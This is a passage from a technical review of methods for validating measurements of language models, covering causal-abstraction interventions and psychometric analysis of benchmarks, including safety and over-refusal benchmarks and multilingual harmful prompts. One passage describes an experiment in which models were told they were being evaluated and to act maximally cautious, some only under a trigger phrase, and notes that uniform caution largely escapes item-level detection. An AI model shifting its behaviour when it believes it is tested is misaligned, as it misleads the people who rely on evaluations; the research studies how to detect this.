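The result is strong evidence at the same-graph level and suggestive evidence at the same-map level. The best layers were similar for most tasks, though earlier for completing repeated patterns of random letters, and in Llama 2 70B they all lay between layers 39 and 43. Since the map copies the entire activation, only the layer could differ between tasks. But such a coarse map gives little information about how the model encodes a request.

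Variengien and Winsor swapped activations only between prompts from the same task. Their closest test to a cross-task swap used a mixed set of story questions, in which some prompts put the question before the story and others put it after. Swaps worked in this set too, so the copied activation reflects the question's meaning and not just the prompt's layout.

Another of their experiments amounts to a small same-values test. They added distracting text that led Pythia-12b to name the wrong city, lowering its accuracy to 15.5%. Copying in the activation from one clean prompt raised accuracy to 97.5%. The value from a clean prompt therefore worked in prompts with distracting text, but every prompt asked for the city, so the test covered only one value of the request.

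The similarity between tasks also depends on the level of detail. Variengien and Winsor identified the individual components of Pythia-2.8b that contributed most to the answer, and found that two different story questions shared only 18% of them on average, compared with 73% to 83% when the measurement was repeated on the same question. Some components retrieved the city only when it had a particular name, such as Cusco. The lookup that appears as one step at the scale of layers is many steps at the scale of components, and neither description is more correct for judging whether the structure is the same.

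### Concepts in different formats

In *Causality ≠ Invariance*, Opiełka, Rosenbusch and Stevenson (2026) studied how models recognise a relation from examples. They used seven concepts, such as antonym, translation and past tense, in three formats: open-ended questions in English, open-ended questions in another language, and multiple-choice questions in English. They looked for two properties in the models' attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens.

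To find the heads that drive the answer, they scrambled a prompt so that its examples no longer showed the relation, as in "House → Cold, Eagle → Small, Clean → ?". They then replaced one head's activation with its average on intact prompts and measured how much the probability of the right answer, "Dirty", rose. To find heads that encode the concept consistently, they checked whether a head's activations were more alike for prompts with the same concept, regardless of format.

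The two measures had none of their five highest-ranked heads in common in any of the four models. Among the top 100, between 6 and 39 heads appeared on both lists. That is about three to seven times the overlap expected by chance given the number of heads in each model, so the two groups are mostly separate but related.

A function vector is the sum of the activations of the top causal heads. Opiełka and colleagues found that the function vectors for one concept were nearly orthogonal between open-ended and multiple-choice prompts, and concluded that these heads encode "antonym in multiple-choice format" rather than "antonym". The cosines alone don't establish this, because a large difference between formats could produce the whole pattern even if the concept were encoded identically in both. Suppose each vector is the sum of a format part of length 3 and a concept part of length 1, with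 all the parts at right angles to one another. Two different concepts in the same format then have a cosine of 0.9, and the same concept in two formats has a cosine of only 0.1. Opiełka and colleagues report an average cosine of 0.90 within a format. Subtracting each format's average vector before computing the cosines would test this explanation.

Their steering experiment shows that the format part affects the output. They gave Llama-3.1-70B a prompt that mixed antonyms with translations into French and ended with "salty". Adding the antonym function vector from English prompts raised the probability of "sweet" by 56 percentage points. The vector from French prompts instead favoured the beginnings of French words for "sweet", and the one from multiple-choice prompts favoured an opening bracket.

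Concept vectors, built from the heads with consistent encoding, raised "sweet" by 35 to 54 points whichever format they came from. But they had little effect when the prompt contained no examples of the concept, so they seem to strengthen a concept already present rather than introduce one.

Opiełka and colleagues also copied activations between formats in Llama-3.1-70B, which tests the same-values level. The table shows the largest average increase in the correct answer's probability from copying any single head's activations.

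| Activations from | Inserted into | Largest rise |
|---|---|---|
| French, open-ended | English, open-ended | 0.41 |
| Multiple choice | English, open-ended | 0.23 |
| English, open-ended | French, open-ended | 0.22 |
| Multiple choice | French, open-ended | 0.12 |
| English, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.02 |
| French, open-ended | Multiple choice | 0.01 |

Values from multiple-choice prompts worked in open-ended ones, but almost no values from open-ended prompts worked in multiple-choice ones. The model may encode the values differently in multiple-choice prompts, or a single head may have too little influence there to restore the answer. Swapping values between multiple-choice prompts would help distinguish these explanations, but that comparison is missing. In every direction, the strongest heads included some of the original causal heads but none of the top five concept heads.

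### Paintings, beliefs and yesterday

The best evidence at the same-map level comes from *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (Steele, Wen and Han, 2026). The prompts give one object two colours, one real and one in another setting, as in "In reality, the cup is blue. In the painting, the cup is green." The other setting can also be someone's belief, an earlier time or a hypothetical situation. A model needs to keep track of both colours and the setting a question is about. Steele and colleagues call the variable that selects the setting a router, and distinguish it from the stored colour.

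They used DAS to find an eight-dimensional subspace that controls the router for one type of setting, then applied it unchanged to the other types. They measured the flip rate, which is the share of swaps that make the model switch to the intended colour. To put the results on a common scale, they defined a transfer index:

index = (flip rate on other types − flip rate of a random subspace) / (flip rate on the original type − flip rate of a random subspace)

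An index of 0 means that the trained subspace transfers no better than a random one of the same size, and 1 means that it works as well on other types as on its own. The index subtracts the random baseline because random subspaces flipped 28% to 38% of answers. For example, if a subspace flips 83% of answers on other types and 100% on its own, and a random one flips 35%, the index is (0.83 − 0.35)/(1.00 − 0.35), or 0.74.

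| Model | Average index | Range over three runs |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.73 | 0.67–0.78 |
| Pythia-2.8b | 0.89 | 0.88–0.89 |
| Falcon3-3B | 0.71 | 0.66–0.74 |

Steele and colleagues decided in advance to count an index of at least 0.7 as evidence of a shared mechanism. All three averages met this threshold, though some runs on Qwen and Falcon fell below it. In a further test, subspaces trained on the past flipped 81% to 90% of answers about the future, compared with about 30% for random subspaces.

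These results concern the map, because Steele and colleagues describe moving the subspace from one type of setting to another, not copying a value from a sentence about a belief into one about yesterday. A shared map would therefore still work if the router had a different zero point, or even the opposite sign, in sentences about beliefs. The prompts are also more alike than ORION's, with nearly the same wording and only four colours.

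The direction had to be trained for the swap to work well. In Qwen, swapping along the difference between average activations flipped 58% of answers, the same share as a random direction in the same test. Swapping along one trained direction flipped 88%, and swapping along four flipped all of them. Swaps along truth directions built from differences in averages may fail in the same way.

Another experiment shows that what looks like one variable may be more than one, even within a single dataset. Steele and colleagues added a rule that blue and green objects go to Anna and red and brown ones go to Ben. In Qwen, a subspace trained to change the reported colour did so every time but never changed the recipient. A subspace trained on the recipient always changed the recipient and changed the reported colour 32% of the time. The separation was less clean in Falcon, where the colour subspace also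 changed the recipient in 49% of cases. A researcher who localises "the colour" from the model's reports may therefore find something that the model doesn't use when it reasons about colour.

### Inputs hidden by an average

In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on a logic task with three conditions, each true half the time. The correct output is true if the first two conditions both hold or the third does. At one location, DAS found a subspace for the output with an IIA of about 78%, which could look like a decent but noisy match.

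In fact the subspace tracked only the third condition. When the first two conditions are not both true, the output simply equals the third, so the two variables are easy to confuse. Swaps then succeed every time if both inputs agree on whether the first two conditions hold together, and half of the time if they disagree. If the three conditions are independent, the inputs agree in 62.5% of pairs, so the expected IIA is

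0.625 × 100% + 0.375 × 50% = 81%

That is close to the observed figure, and it needs no noise at all.

Li and colleagues' method, bucketing, finds such patterns without anyone specifying them in advance. It links two inputs if swaps in both directions give the predicted outputs, then searches for large groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. A classifier trained on the groups shows which property separates them and can sort new inputs. In the logic task, the classifier separated inputs by whether the first two conditions were both true.

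In a longer task, Gemma-2-2B read ten short statements, such as "John fills a cup with beer", and answered a question about one of them. Earlier researchers had hypothesized that the model stores the position of the relevant statement. Bucketing showed that swaps worked well for the first three positions and the last, but poorly for the six in between. Two datasets with different list lengths could therefore give very different IIAs, even if the model treated any given position in the same way.

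A map can have a high IIA within a group without carrying the variable. Li and colleagues trained a map on Llama-3.1-8B for the language spoken in a city, and its overall IIA was 14%. Using bucketing, they found a group of English-speaking cities and a group of Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of about 98%. But a swap between two cities in the same group should leave the language unchanged, so a map that did nothing would also score well. Only swaps between languages can show that the map carries the variable, and these mostly failed.

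The same problem can arise with datasets. If swaps always succeed within dataset A and within dataset B but only half the time between them, a balanced mixture has an IIA of 75%. Reporting swaps from A to B and from B to A separately would reveal the problem, as the table does for question formats.

### Choosing pairs that can fail

Mueller and colleagues built their benchmark around pairs of inputs for which competing variables predict different answers. For multiple-choice questions, their algorithm first finds the position of the right answer and then its letter. Suppose the base question labels its options A to D, while the source question labels them Q to T, with the right answer second. Swapping the position should make the model output B, the second letter in the base question, while swapping the letter should make it output R. A map that does not distinguish the two variables will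 fail on one of them.

The benchmark fixes the pairs in advance, excludes inputs that the model gets wrong, and keeps a private test set to discourage overfitting. For the position variable in Gemma-2-2B, DAS reached an IIA of 93% at the best layer on simple questions about colours and 88% on school science questions. The averages over layers were 77% and 76%, respectively. Because each task had its own trained map, the results support the same-graph level for these two datasets but do not establish the higher levels.

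The choice of pairs also affects the score. Mueller and colleagues report 70% at the best layer for the language variable in Llama-3.1-8B, while Li and colleagues found 14% in the same model. But half of the test prompts in Mueller and colleagues' benchmark ask about something other than language, so the swap should leave their answers unchanged, which may explain much of the gap.

### Maps that can fit anything

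Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) raise a more basic objection in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*. DAS allows only linear maps, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible map. They prove that, under fairly weak assumptions, an unrestricted map can match any network to any algorithm. One assumption is that different inputs produce different activations. A flexible enough map could then identify the input from its activation, compute the algorithm's variables, and, after a swap, produce an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher would then be attributing the map's computation to the network.

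Experiments on sentences like the one about Mary and John going to the store confirmed this. With non-linear maps, language models with random weights reached an IIA of 100%. The maps were also near-perfect for small trained models that could not do the task. As training progressed, simpler maps were enough, so the complexity of the map may itself carry information about the model.

Unrestricted maps would make all three levels trivial. Every algorithm would fit every dataset, and a single map could detect the dataset and apply a separate rule for each one, or translate values between datasets.

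Steele and colleagues answer that their maps are linear, that they compare the maps with random subspaces, and that the maps transfer to types of setting they were not trained on. These replies vary in strength. Linearity removes the triviality, but a linear search would miss any information encoded non-linearly, and there is evidence that models encode some information this way. Mueller and colleagues leave open whether the carry variable is absent or just encoded non-linearly.

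A random subspace shows what a swap of that size achieves without training, but not what training could achieve on a network that lacks the variable. Training the same kind of map on a model with random weights would be a fairer comparison. Transfer is the most convincing evidence that the model has the variable, because a map fitted to hypotheticals was not trained on beliefs. This evidence is weaker here because the two sets of prompts have very similar wording.

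Philosophers raised this objection before language models existed, worrying that loose rules for matching physical states to computational ones would make almost any object count as running almost any program. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, review that debate and argue that the question of which maps to allow is best studied together with generalisation and prediction. A researcher could apply this by fixing the map on some datasets, then predicting the effects of swaps on others before running the swaps.

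### Several explanations for one network

Restricting the maps doesn't guarantee a unique explanation. In the circuit that Geiger and colleagues use as an example, one gate checks whether the first two of four inputs match, another checks whether the last two match, and the output is true if the two checks agree. The same states can also be described by keeping the first check and replacing the second with a variable that already holds the final output. No information is lost, because the first check and the output together determine the second check. But under this description the network calculates the answer directly and then copies it, instead of comparing two intermediate results.

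The two descriptions differ in what counts as changing one variable. Flipping only the first check changes the output in the original circuit, but not in the other description, where holding the second variable fixed means flipping both of the original checks. Sutter and colleagues cite Maxime Méloux and colleagues, who showed that many algorithms can align with one network.

Interventions can sometimes show which algorithm a model uses, even when the candidates always give the same output. The logic task of Li and colleagues has two equivalent formulas, "(1 and 2) or 3" and "(1 or 3) and (2 or 3)". Using swaps, they located a variable for "1 and 2", which appears only in the first formula. Finding that one graph fits both datasets in a comparison is weak evidence unless the researcher has also found that plausible alternatives fit worse.

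### Activations that no input produces

A swap combines part of one activation with the rest of another, so the result may be an activation the model would never produce by itself. Aleksandar Makelov, Georg Lange and Neel Nanda showed in 2023 that this can create a false success. Suppose one coordinate of the activations is +1 or −1 according to the variable but has no effect on the output, while another affects the output but is always 0. Swapping the component along the diagonal between them from (1, 0) into (−1, 0) gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now 1, and the output may change just as the algorithm predicts. IIA would then be high even though the model never uses either coordinate to pass on the variable.

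Variengien and Winsor compared their swaps with ordinary prompts that had the same story and question. After a swap, the attention heads' direct contributions to the answer were about 11% weaker than on the ordinary prompts, while the other main components' contributions were about 5% stronger. The components that contributed most in each case overlapped by 57%. The model therefore worked in a broadly similar way in both cases, at least for the one model and task they examined.

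Swaps between datasets are more likely to disrupt the model than swaps within one, because the source and base activations differ in more ways. If a "true" value taken from a city statement doesn't have the expected effect on an arithmetic statement, the two datasets may encode truth differently, or the mixed activation may have disrupted the model. Swapping a value between two arithmetic statements, along the same direction and with a change of similar size, would help separate these explanations. If that swap works and the one from the city statement fails, disruption is less likely to be the cause.

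## Benchmark scores across items, models and languages

Researchers can run a benchmark on any model that answers questions, even if they can't inspect its activations. They can therefore work much as psychologists do, giving the same items to many test-takers. When they run several benchmarks on the same models, they can treat each benchmark as an indicator and use factor analysis to test whether the benchmarks all measure one ability.

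### Eight safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, collected answers from 192 language models to eight safety benchmarks. They fitted the two-parameter IRT model to each benchmark separately, giving each language model up to eight ability estimates. They then ran a factor analysis on the correlations between these abilities, using the 134 models with valid scores on every item.

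One factor explained 47% of the variance and fitted badly, with an RMSEA of 0.32. Two factors explained 69%, with a CFI of 0.88. Three explained 77% and raised CFI to 0.97, above the stricter guideline of 0.95. But RMSEA did not reach the guideline for close fit with any number of factors. When the researchers analysed the individual items directly, two dimensions gave the best BIC, a criterion that penalises extra parameters. They consider only the claim of "at least two" abilities to be robust.

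| Benchmark | Described as testing | Scoring method | Factor in the three-factor model |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| SORRY-Bench | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| AHB | Harm refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness |
| OR-Bench-Hard | Over-refusal | Language model | Refusal strictness, reversed |
| Do-Not-Answer | Harm refusal | Classifier | Truthfulness |
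| TruthfulQA | Truthfulness | Text similarity | Truthfulness |
| AdvBench | Harm refusal | String matching | Contextual harm |
| Health-ORSC | Contextual harm | String matching | Contextual harm |

The five benchmarks described as tests of harm refusal fall on three different factors. HarmBench and SORRY-Bench are close to interchangeable, with a correlation of 0.89 between the abilities they measure. Replacing HarmBench with Do-Not-Answer, another of the five, would change what a developer is measuring.

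The meaning of the other two factors is less certain. Each rests on only two benchmarks, whose abilities correlate at 0.52 for one factor and 0.58 for the other. AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which share a factor, are the only benchmarks scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the reply, so their factor may partly reflect how models word their answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues describe the factor names as summaries rather than validated constructs.

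Models score higher on OR-Bench-Hard when they answer harmless requests that look harmful, so its negative loading on refusal strictness makes sense. The loading is a problem only when someone averages scores across benchmarks. If a model starts refusing more requests of every kind, its HarmBench score rises and its OR-Bench-Hard score falls, so the average may hardly change. Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging gives a coherent measure of strictness, but a high score on that combined measure is no longer clearly good.

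The pool of models limits how much detail these data can support. Federiakin (2025), in *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology*, points out that psychometric models need more test-takers than benchmark work often has. Here, 134 models were tested on about 5,000 items. To check how stable the item estimates were, Fonseca Rivera and colleagues split the models into two halves, picked the 25 AdvBench items with the highest discrimination in one half, and estimated them again in the other. The items kept only 28% of their apparent discrimination. Adding prior assumptions that limit extreme estimates raised this to 68%. The models are also related. Of the 192, 36 come from the Qwen family, and two catalogue entries appeared to be the same model under different names.

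### Model size as a common cause

Model size could make benchmark scores correlate, just as height and vocabulary correlate among schoolchildren because both increase with age. If two tasks each correlate at 0.7 with size and have nothing else in common, they will correlate with each other at 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. A factor analysis that doesn't include size could then appear to show a general ability.

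Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, looked for this effect in the scores of 4,395 open models on 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning and language problems. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64. In an ordinary factor analysis with five factors, one factor accounted for 72% of the variance the tasks shared. A curve based on the logarithm of model size explained 47% of the variation in models' scores on this factor.

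Kearns then built a model in which size influences the abilities. It also transforms each score B to

log((B − c) / (1 − B))

where c is the score expected from guessing. In this model the dominant factor split into several. Kearns concludes that the general factor was illusory, a stand-in for size. However, the comparison between the versions doesn't support giving size the credit:

| Scores | Size included? | Shares of common variance for the largest factors |
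|---|---|---|
| Raw | No | 72%, 16% |
| Transformed | No | 41%, 37%, 14% |
| Transformed | Yes | 41%, 36%, 14% |

Transforming the scores is enough to produce the split, and adding size barely changes it. The transformation stretches differences near the guessing level. On a task with two options, a rise from 51% to 60% becomes about 2.5 units, while a rise from 70% to 79% becomes 0.7. The number of abilities the analysis finds therefore depends on the scale the researcher uses for the scores.

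The raw correlations give a more direct estimate of the effect of size. After Kearns removed the part of each score that size predicted, the average correlation between tasks fell from 0.64 to 0.48. Most of the correlation remains, and it could reflect a general ability or another shared cause, such as similar training data. The 4,395 models are also far from independent, because the leaderboard that supplied the scores covers only 64 architectures.

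Even a factor that correlated perfectly with model size might be an ability, since larger models could have more of some general skill that helps with many tasks. Researchers could divide models into small, medium and large groups and test whether the tasks keep the same factors and loadings in each. If the general factor came only from mixing models of different sizes, it should largely disappear among models of similar size.

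### One benchmark, several abilities

The items of a single benchmark can measure different abilities too. *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) tests this on HarmBench, using results for 81 models from HELM Safety, a public leaderboard. Three other datasets on the leaderboard also seemed to test refusal, but nearly every model passed nearly every item, which left too little variation to analyse. Of the 398 usable HarmBench items, 199 are direct harmful requests, 99 are harmful requests within a longer context, and 100 are requests for copyrighted text.

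The researchers hid a fifth of the responses, fitted various IRT models to the rest, and compared their predictions for the hidden ones. They scored the predictions by log-loss, the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to the actual outcome, so lower is better. The last column of the table converts each log-loss to the geometric mean of these probabilities.

| IRT model | Log-loss | Typical probability given to the actual outcome |
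|---|---|---|
| One ability; items differ in difficulty and discrimination | 0.470 | 63% |
| One ability; items differ only in difficulty | 0.330 | 72% |
| One ability; difficulty, discrimination and guessing | 0.322 | 72% |
| Two to ten abilities, with no grouping of items in advance | 0.282–0.287 | 75% |
| Three abilities, one for each type of request | 0.258 | 77% |
| Seven abilities, one for each topic | 0.255 | 77% |

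The first row makes a single ability look worse than it should. Its model is more flexible than the second row's but performs much worse, which suggests that 81 models were too few to estimate so many discriminations well. Comparing 0.322 with 0.258 is fairer. The improvement is modest, but it appeared in all five random splits.

The copyright items account for much of the evidence for more than one ability. In the three-ability model, the abilities for direct and contextual requests correlate at 0.79, while the copyright ability correlates with them at 0.45 and 0.60. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing protected text depends largely on what a model memorised in training, and less on its tendency to refuse. When they removed the copyright items, two abilities still predicted better than one, but only slightly (0.278 to 0.293).

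The test could overstate the advantage of extra dimensions because it hid individual responses rather than whole models. An extra dimension could therefore improve the predictions just by capturing what models from one family have in common. This is less of a concern for the three-ability model, because the researchers fixed the grouping of its items in advance.

One could defend HarmBench's score as only an average over a range of harmful requests. Federiakin thinks most benchmark authors implicitly take this view, treating their items as a sample of everything the benchmark is meant to cover. Psychometricians usually assume instead that one underlying variable causes the answers. An average over several abilities can still be a useful summary, but two models with the same average may refuse different requests.

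### A second ability that looks like item bias

If a score mixes two abilities, matching test-takers on that score can make fair items appear biased. Suppose a benchmark has 300 dangerous requests and 100 requests for copyrighted text, and compare one model from each of two developers:

| Items | Refused by developer A's model | Refused by developer B's model | Odds ratio, A to B |
|---|---|---|---|
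| Dangerous requests | 80% | 70% | 1.7 |
| Copyright requests | 60% | 90% | 0.17 |
| All 400 | 75% | 75% | 1.0 |

The two models have the same total score, so a test for differential item functioning (DIF) would treat them as equally able. Every copyright item would then seem to favour B, and every dangerous request would seem to favour A, even though each item may work identically for both developers once models are matched on the ability it measures. The items would look biased because of a configural problem, which is that the score combines different abilities into one total.

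Stewart and colleagues found a pattern like this when they compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 from Anthropic. They sorted the models into three bands by estimated ability and applied the Mantel-Haenszel test to each item. To account for testing 398 items at once, they simulated 5,000 sets of responses without bias and took the largest result from each set. They flagged an item only if its result exceeded nearly all of these.

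| Matched on | Items flagged by Mantel-Haenszel | Items flagged by logistic regression |
|---|---|---|
| One overall ability | 13 | 17 |
| Three abilities, by type of request | 1 | 2 |
| Seven abilities, by topic | 2 | 5 |

Mixed abilities would produce this result, but real bias could also disappear in the same way. If every copyright item favoured Anthropic's models by the same amount, their estimated copyright ability would rise to match, and no copyright item would appear biased. Stewart and colleagues acknowledge that narrower scores can absorb real differences between developers.

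The eleven models are also split into three bands, which leaves fewer than four per band on average. If most of one developer's models fall in the same band, there is little to compare. Models from one developer also share training methods, so a quirk of one training process could look like a consistent difference between companies.

A second comparison, between open and closed models, shows that a large gap in scores can occur without DIF. Closed models averaged 0.78 and open models 0.51, but no item was flagged, even with matching on overall ability.

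Fonseca Rivera and colleagues give an example of a change that item-level tests tend to miss. They told models that they were being evaluated and should be as cautious as possible. In some runs the instruction applied to every HarmBench item, and in others it applied only to one category of harm or to prompts containing a trigger phrase. They then checked whether each model's pattern of passes and failures was plausible for its estimated ability. This check detected at least 90% of the selective runs but only 35% of the uniform ones. Uniform caution raised the models' estimated ability by a median of 1.69 log odds and made them look like ordinary, stricter models. To detect it, the researchers needed an earlier estimate of each model's ability as an outside anchor.

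### Maths problems in eleven languages

Translation allows a closer test, because the items keep their content while the language changes. Besides comparing rankings and difficulties on the MGSM maths problems, Dhar and colleagues measured how well each item parameter agreed across the 11 languages. They used Kendall's W, which is 1 if every language puts the items in the same order. For m languages with an average rank correlation of r̄ between pairs,

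W = (1 + (m − 1) r̄) / m

With 11 languages, unrelated orderings give a W of about 0.09.

| Item parameter | W | Average correlation between two languages |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty, when items differ only in difficulty | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Difficulty, two-parameter model | 0.53 | 0.48 |
| Guessing, three-parameter model | 0.41 | 0.35 |
| Discrimination, two-parameter model | 0.19 | 0.10 |

Problems that are hard in one language tend to be hard in another, but how well a problem separates strong models from weak ones in English (its discrimination) barely predicts how well it does so in Japanese. Global MMLU, a translated exam in seven languages, shows the same pattern. Across six subject areas, agreement between languages (W) ranged from 0.42 to 0.64 for difficulty and from 0.13 to 0.32 for discrimination. Unrelated orderings would give a W of 0.14.

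Under metric invariance, the items' discriminations could differ between languages only by a common factor, which wouldn't change the order of the items. W would then be below 1 only because of estimation error. Discrimination is hard to estimate from about a hundred models, so error could in principle explain the low value.

To check, Dhar and colleagues split the models in half at random and estimated the discriminations twice within each language. The two sets of estimates correlated at 0.61 on average. The Spearman-Brown formula, which corrects for using only half the models, puts the reliability of the full estimates at about 0.76. If the true discriminations were the same in every language, estimates from two languages should correlate at roughly 0.76. The observed correlation was 0.10, and random error can't explain a gap that large. Dhar and colleagues also checked whether the agreement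 on difficulty came mainly from similar European languages. When they removed all the Indo-European languages, W rose slightly, to 0.56.

The split-half check covers only MGSM. Both halves can contain models from the same family, which may make the same mistakes on a particular translation, so a new set of models might agree less well. Every model had fewer than 20 billion parameters, and larger models might show a different pattern.

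These results are evidence against metric invariance at the level of single items, though not a formal test of it. They also complicate the earlier finding that 48% of the tested problems shifted in difficulty relative to English, because that analysis assumed equal discriminations. If a problem discriminates more strongly in one language, the difference may appear in that analysis as a shift in difficulty.

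Whole-test scores may be affected less. Suppose two problems have difficulty 0, and one has a discrimination of 2 in English and 1 in Thai, while the other has the reverse. Raising a model's ability from 0 to 1 lifts its chance of passing a problem from 50% to 88% if the discrimination is 2, and to 73% if it is 1. The gain on each problem depends on the language, but the total gain over the pair is the same in both languages. With 250 problems, much of the disagreement could cancel in this way, but not if discriminations were lower overall in one language.

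The order of item difficulties can also agree across languages even when the difficulties themselves shift a lot. In Global MMLU, the order agreed better across languages in science and medicine than in other subjects, with an average W of 0.65 against 0.56. Yet the STEM category had the highest share of items flagged for DIF, at 45%, against 24% in the humanities. If difficulties are widely spread, an item's difficulty can change a lot without changing its rank.

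### Harmful prompts in ten languages

Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, fitted a single IRT model to all languages at once. Their data came from MultiJail, which has 315 harmful prompts in each of ten languages. They tested 61 model configurations, with ten replies per prompt, and modelled the chance of a safe reply as

P(safe) = σ( α_i [ (θ_j + δ_jL) − (β_i + γ_L + τ_iL) ] )

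Here σ is the S-shaped logistic function. The safety of model j is θ_j, adjusted by δ_jL in language L. The difficulty of prompt i in English is β_i. The extra difficulty of language L as a whole is γ_L, and τ_iL is the extra difficulty specific to prompt i in language L, which is its DIF. The discrimination α_i has no language subscript, so the statistical model assumes metric invariance.

Separating τ from γ requires anchors. Zhang and colleagues first tried purification, but it left no anchors because no prompt was stable enough in all ten languages. They then dropped prompts that nearly every model handled safely or nearly every model handled unsafely, compared each remaining prompt's estimated curve in English with its curve in every other language, and kept the 40 prompts whose curves differed least on average. They held τ for these 40 close to zero without fixing it at zero.

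They tested the procedure on simulated data in which they knew which prompts were biased. The table shows the percentage of chosen anchors that were biased. Choosing anchors at random would give about the percentage in the first column.

| Biased prompts in the data | Half biased each way | All biased the same way | Mix like that in the real estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.4% | 0.5% | 2.5% |
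| 25% | 0.9% | 8% | 9% |
| 40% | 2% | 34% | 17% |
| 50% | 4% | 60% | 27% |

When half the prompts shared the same bias, the method did worse than chance. Anchor selection fails here because the biased items are no longer a minority that stands out. The results in the last column are more encouraging, but they use estimates from the same anchors.

Another of their checks casts doubt on the shared discrimination. They used logistic regressions to test for non-uniform DIF, which indicates unequal loadings. On average, the anchors showed it in 3 of the 9 other languages, and the remaining candidate prompts showed it in 5.6. Such tests may flag too many items because the configurations are related, but the result is consistent with the unstable discriminations in the maths data.

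The prompt-specific terms, τ, capture real effects, since including them raised the AUROC for predicting hidden responses from 0.89 to 0.94. Native speakers who reviewed the worst prompts found six serious mistranslations, such as "hot-wire a car" rendered as "warm a car". But overall translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The list of the 100 most affected prompts also depends on the reference language, and replacing English with another language changed almost half of the list on average.

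Zhang and colleagues report that 22 of the 61 configurations were least safe in English, contrary to the usual expectation that safeguards weaken in less common languages. The configurations are 16 base models run at up to four sampling settings each. With only one setting counted per model, 6 of the 16 were least safe in English. Four of the base models are versions of Grok, whose harmful replies ranged from 22% of prompts in English to 12% in Bengali. The small number of model families also limits prediction. When the researchers held out an entire family, each prompt's average safety rate in each language predicted that family's responses better than the full IRT model did (AUROC 0.86 versus 0.83).

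They also conclude that safety is mainly one-dimensional, which seems to contradict the HarmBench audit. Their main evidence is that the largest factor in the responses was 7.4 times the size of the second, where they required a ratio of 3. But two equally large groups of items can produce that ratio while measuring different abilities. If the abilities correlate at r, the ratio is about

(1 + r) / (1 − r)

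which is 7.4 when r is 0.76. That is close to the 0.79 between direct and contextual requests in HarmBench. One study asked whether a single factor dominates and the other whether a second one improves predictions, and both answers can be yes. In a second multilingual dataset, XSafety, the ratio was only 3.3.

### Questionnaires written for people

Questions about values or personality usually have no correct answer, so a shift in scores can't be checked against one. In *GYROval*, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) gave 20 models choices between two defensible actions and recorded how often each model chose the one associated with a particular cultural value. They also tested 11 of the models in Russian. The ranking of the models held up across languages, topics and assigned roles, but the scores moved by more than 20% of the scale. The Russian version might make one option more attractive,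 or the models might express different values in Russian. A stable ranking is compatible with both explanations, and 11 models is a small sample for testing whether the ranking is stable. Didenko and colleagues note that, with panels of 11 to 20 models, tests designed to have a 5% false-positive rate can have a rate of 8% to 12%.

Researchers can give language models a questionnaire written for people and treat humans and models as two groups answering the same items. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, used a survey of 263 Lithuanian employees about organisational change, engagement and performance at work. They gave 37 language models the profiles of real respondents and asked the models to answer as those people would. The models used less of the response scale than the employees did, with a standard deviation of answers within one questionnaire of 0.79 points,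 compared with 1.19 for the employees.

To compare the factor structure, they used Tucker's congruence coefficient. For loadings a in one group and b in the other, it is

φ = Σab / √(Σa² × Σb²)

A high φ can be misleading when all the loadings are positive. Loadings of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 in people and 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 in a language model give a φ of 0.90, although the order is reversed. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė therefore compared φ with its values after shuffling the items. On the scale for work engagement, 10 of the 37 models matched the human structure no better than shuffled items did. Those 10 may still have the human structure, because shuffling changes φ little if people's loadings are all similar.

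Pairs of items with opposite meanings provide a sharper test. Many questionnaires include reverse-worded items, such as "I am introverted" in a scale for extraversion, and people who agree with one kind tend to disagree with the other. In a study from 2023, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues found that language models often agree with both. Let η be extraversion and let a be a tendency to agree with any statement. If the two answers are

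x₁ = η + a + ε₁ and x₂ = −η + a + ε₂

and η, a and the errors are unrelated, the covariance between the answers is the variance of a minus the variance of η. In people, extraversion varies more than the tendency to agree, so the correlation is negative. In language models the correlation is positive, which would follow if the tendency to agree varied more. The two groups then fail configural invariance, because the main thing the items measure in the models is agreement.

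The usual scoring rule hides the problem. On a scale from 1 to 5, a model that answers 4 to both items gets a 2 on the reversed one after scoring, so its average is 3 and it looks moderately extraverted. If a scale has no reverse-worded items, as with the work performance questionnaire in the Lithuanian survey, the same response pattern would produce a high score and very consistent answers.

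## How much invariance is enough

Psychometricians disagree about whether researchers need measurement invariance before they compare groups. Leitgöb and colleagues write that invariance "simply guarantees that the measures at hand can be compared". *The dire disregard of measurement invariance testing in psychological science* (2025) holds that comparing average questionnaire scores is meaningful and unbiased only if the questionnaire is invariant. Many researchers who require invariance accept partial scalar invariance, where enough items have equal loadings and intercepts to serve as anchors. Critics reply that a failed test is weaker evidence of a bad measure than it seems, and that hardly any questionnaire meets even the partial standard across many countries. Few of the probes and benchmarks discussed so far would meet it either.

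### The case against requiring invariance

Welzel, Brunkert and colleagues (2021), in *Non-Invariance?*, trace much non-invariance to the arithmetic of survey scales with fixed endpoints. When a country's average is near the lowest or highest possible answer, its answers can't vary much.

As an invented example, take two questions answered on a scale from 1 to 7. Without the limits, people's answers would be 4 + η + error on the first question and 6 + η + error on the second, in every country. Both η and the error have a standard deviation of 1, and anyone whose answer would fall outside the scale picks 1 or 7. The average of η is 0 in country A and −3 in country B. Fitting a straight line to the answers gives these loadings:

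| | Country A | Country B |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 0.97 | 0.50 |
| Second question | 0.76 | 0.92 |

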